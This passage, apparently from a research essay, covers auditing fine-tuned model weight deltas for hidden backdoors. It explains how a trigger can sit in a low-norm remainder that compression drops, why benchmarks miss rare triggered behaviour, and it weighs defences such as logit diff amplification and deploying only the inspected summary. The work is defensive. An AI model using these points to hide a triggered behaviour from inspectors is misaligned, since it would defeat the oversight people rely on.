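A small remainder can still have a large effect on unusual inputs. Suppose S keeps the leading direction of a 4,096×4,096 delta, with 99% of the energy, and R contains one direction a tenth as strong. An unrelated input typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so S changes the output by about 1/64 of its maximum effect. If a trigger produces an input entirely along R's direction, R changes the output by a tenth of that maximum, more than six times as much as S changes it for the unrelated input. Shiromani found that RL updates affect outputs far more than random changes of the same size, which is another reason not to judge a remainder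 by its norm.

Benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal the problem. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including one, and the behaviour would change the average score by about a thousandth of a percentage point. The summary and the full model could have the same scores even if only the full model had a backdoor. For example, one-bit compression removed the planted trigger from a Llama model, so someone who inspected only the compressed version would have missed the trigger in the original.

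Developers can reduce this risk by comparing the summary and the full model on many prompts, or by applying the same reading methods to R. They can also make rare behaviours more common by exaggerating the difference between two models, a technique called logit diff amplification (*Diff Mining*, 2026). Suppose the base model chooses a token 0.001% of the time and the tuned model chooses it 0.1% of the time. Doubling the difference between their log-probabilities raises this to about 9%. But if a behaviour needs a secret trigger, the models may hardly differ until someone enters it, so there would be little to amplify.

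Alternatively, the developer can discard R and deploy the base model plus S, so that the running update is the same one they inspected. This is most promising for RL, because Cai and colleagues found that keeping only the leading direction of each matrix preserved nearly all the accuracy. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model in the TinyLoRA experiments, that would mean 196 directions, few enough to examine one by one.

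However, the developer would have to retest the new model, because compression can weaken useful behaviours too. Deploying S also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. If an inspector can explain only a quarter of the 196 directions, the other three quarters are still in the model. Likewise, if a developer compresses a delta to one bit per weight but reads only its 20 strongest directions, the rest of the compressed delta is still in the model.

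Inspecting a summary but deploying the full model makes most sense when the aim is to find problems rather than to rule them out. The full model keeps its tested performance, and reviewers can check anything suspicious in the summary against it. The method also takes little enough compute to use on many fine-tuned models, and WeightWatch can continue to monitor a model after release.

Deploying the summary makes more sense when a hidden behaviour would be worse than losing some accuracy and doing another round of testing. It is most practical for a model with a narrow purpose, because the developer can test most of what the model needs to do. A developer who already compresses deltas to serve many models from one machine has to test the compressed versions anyway, so the main extra work is reading them.
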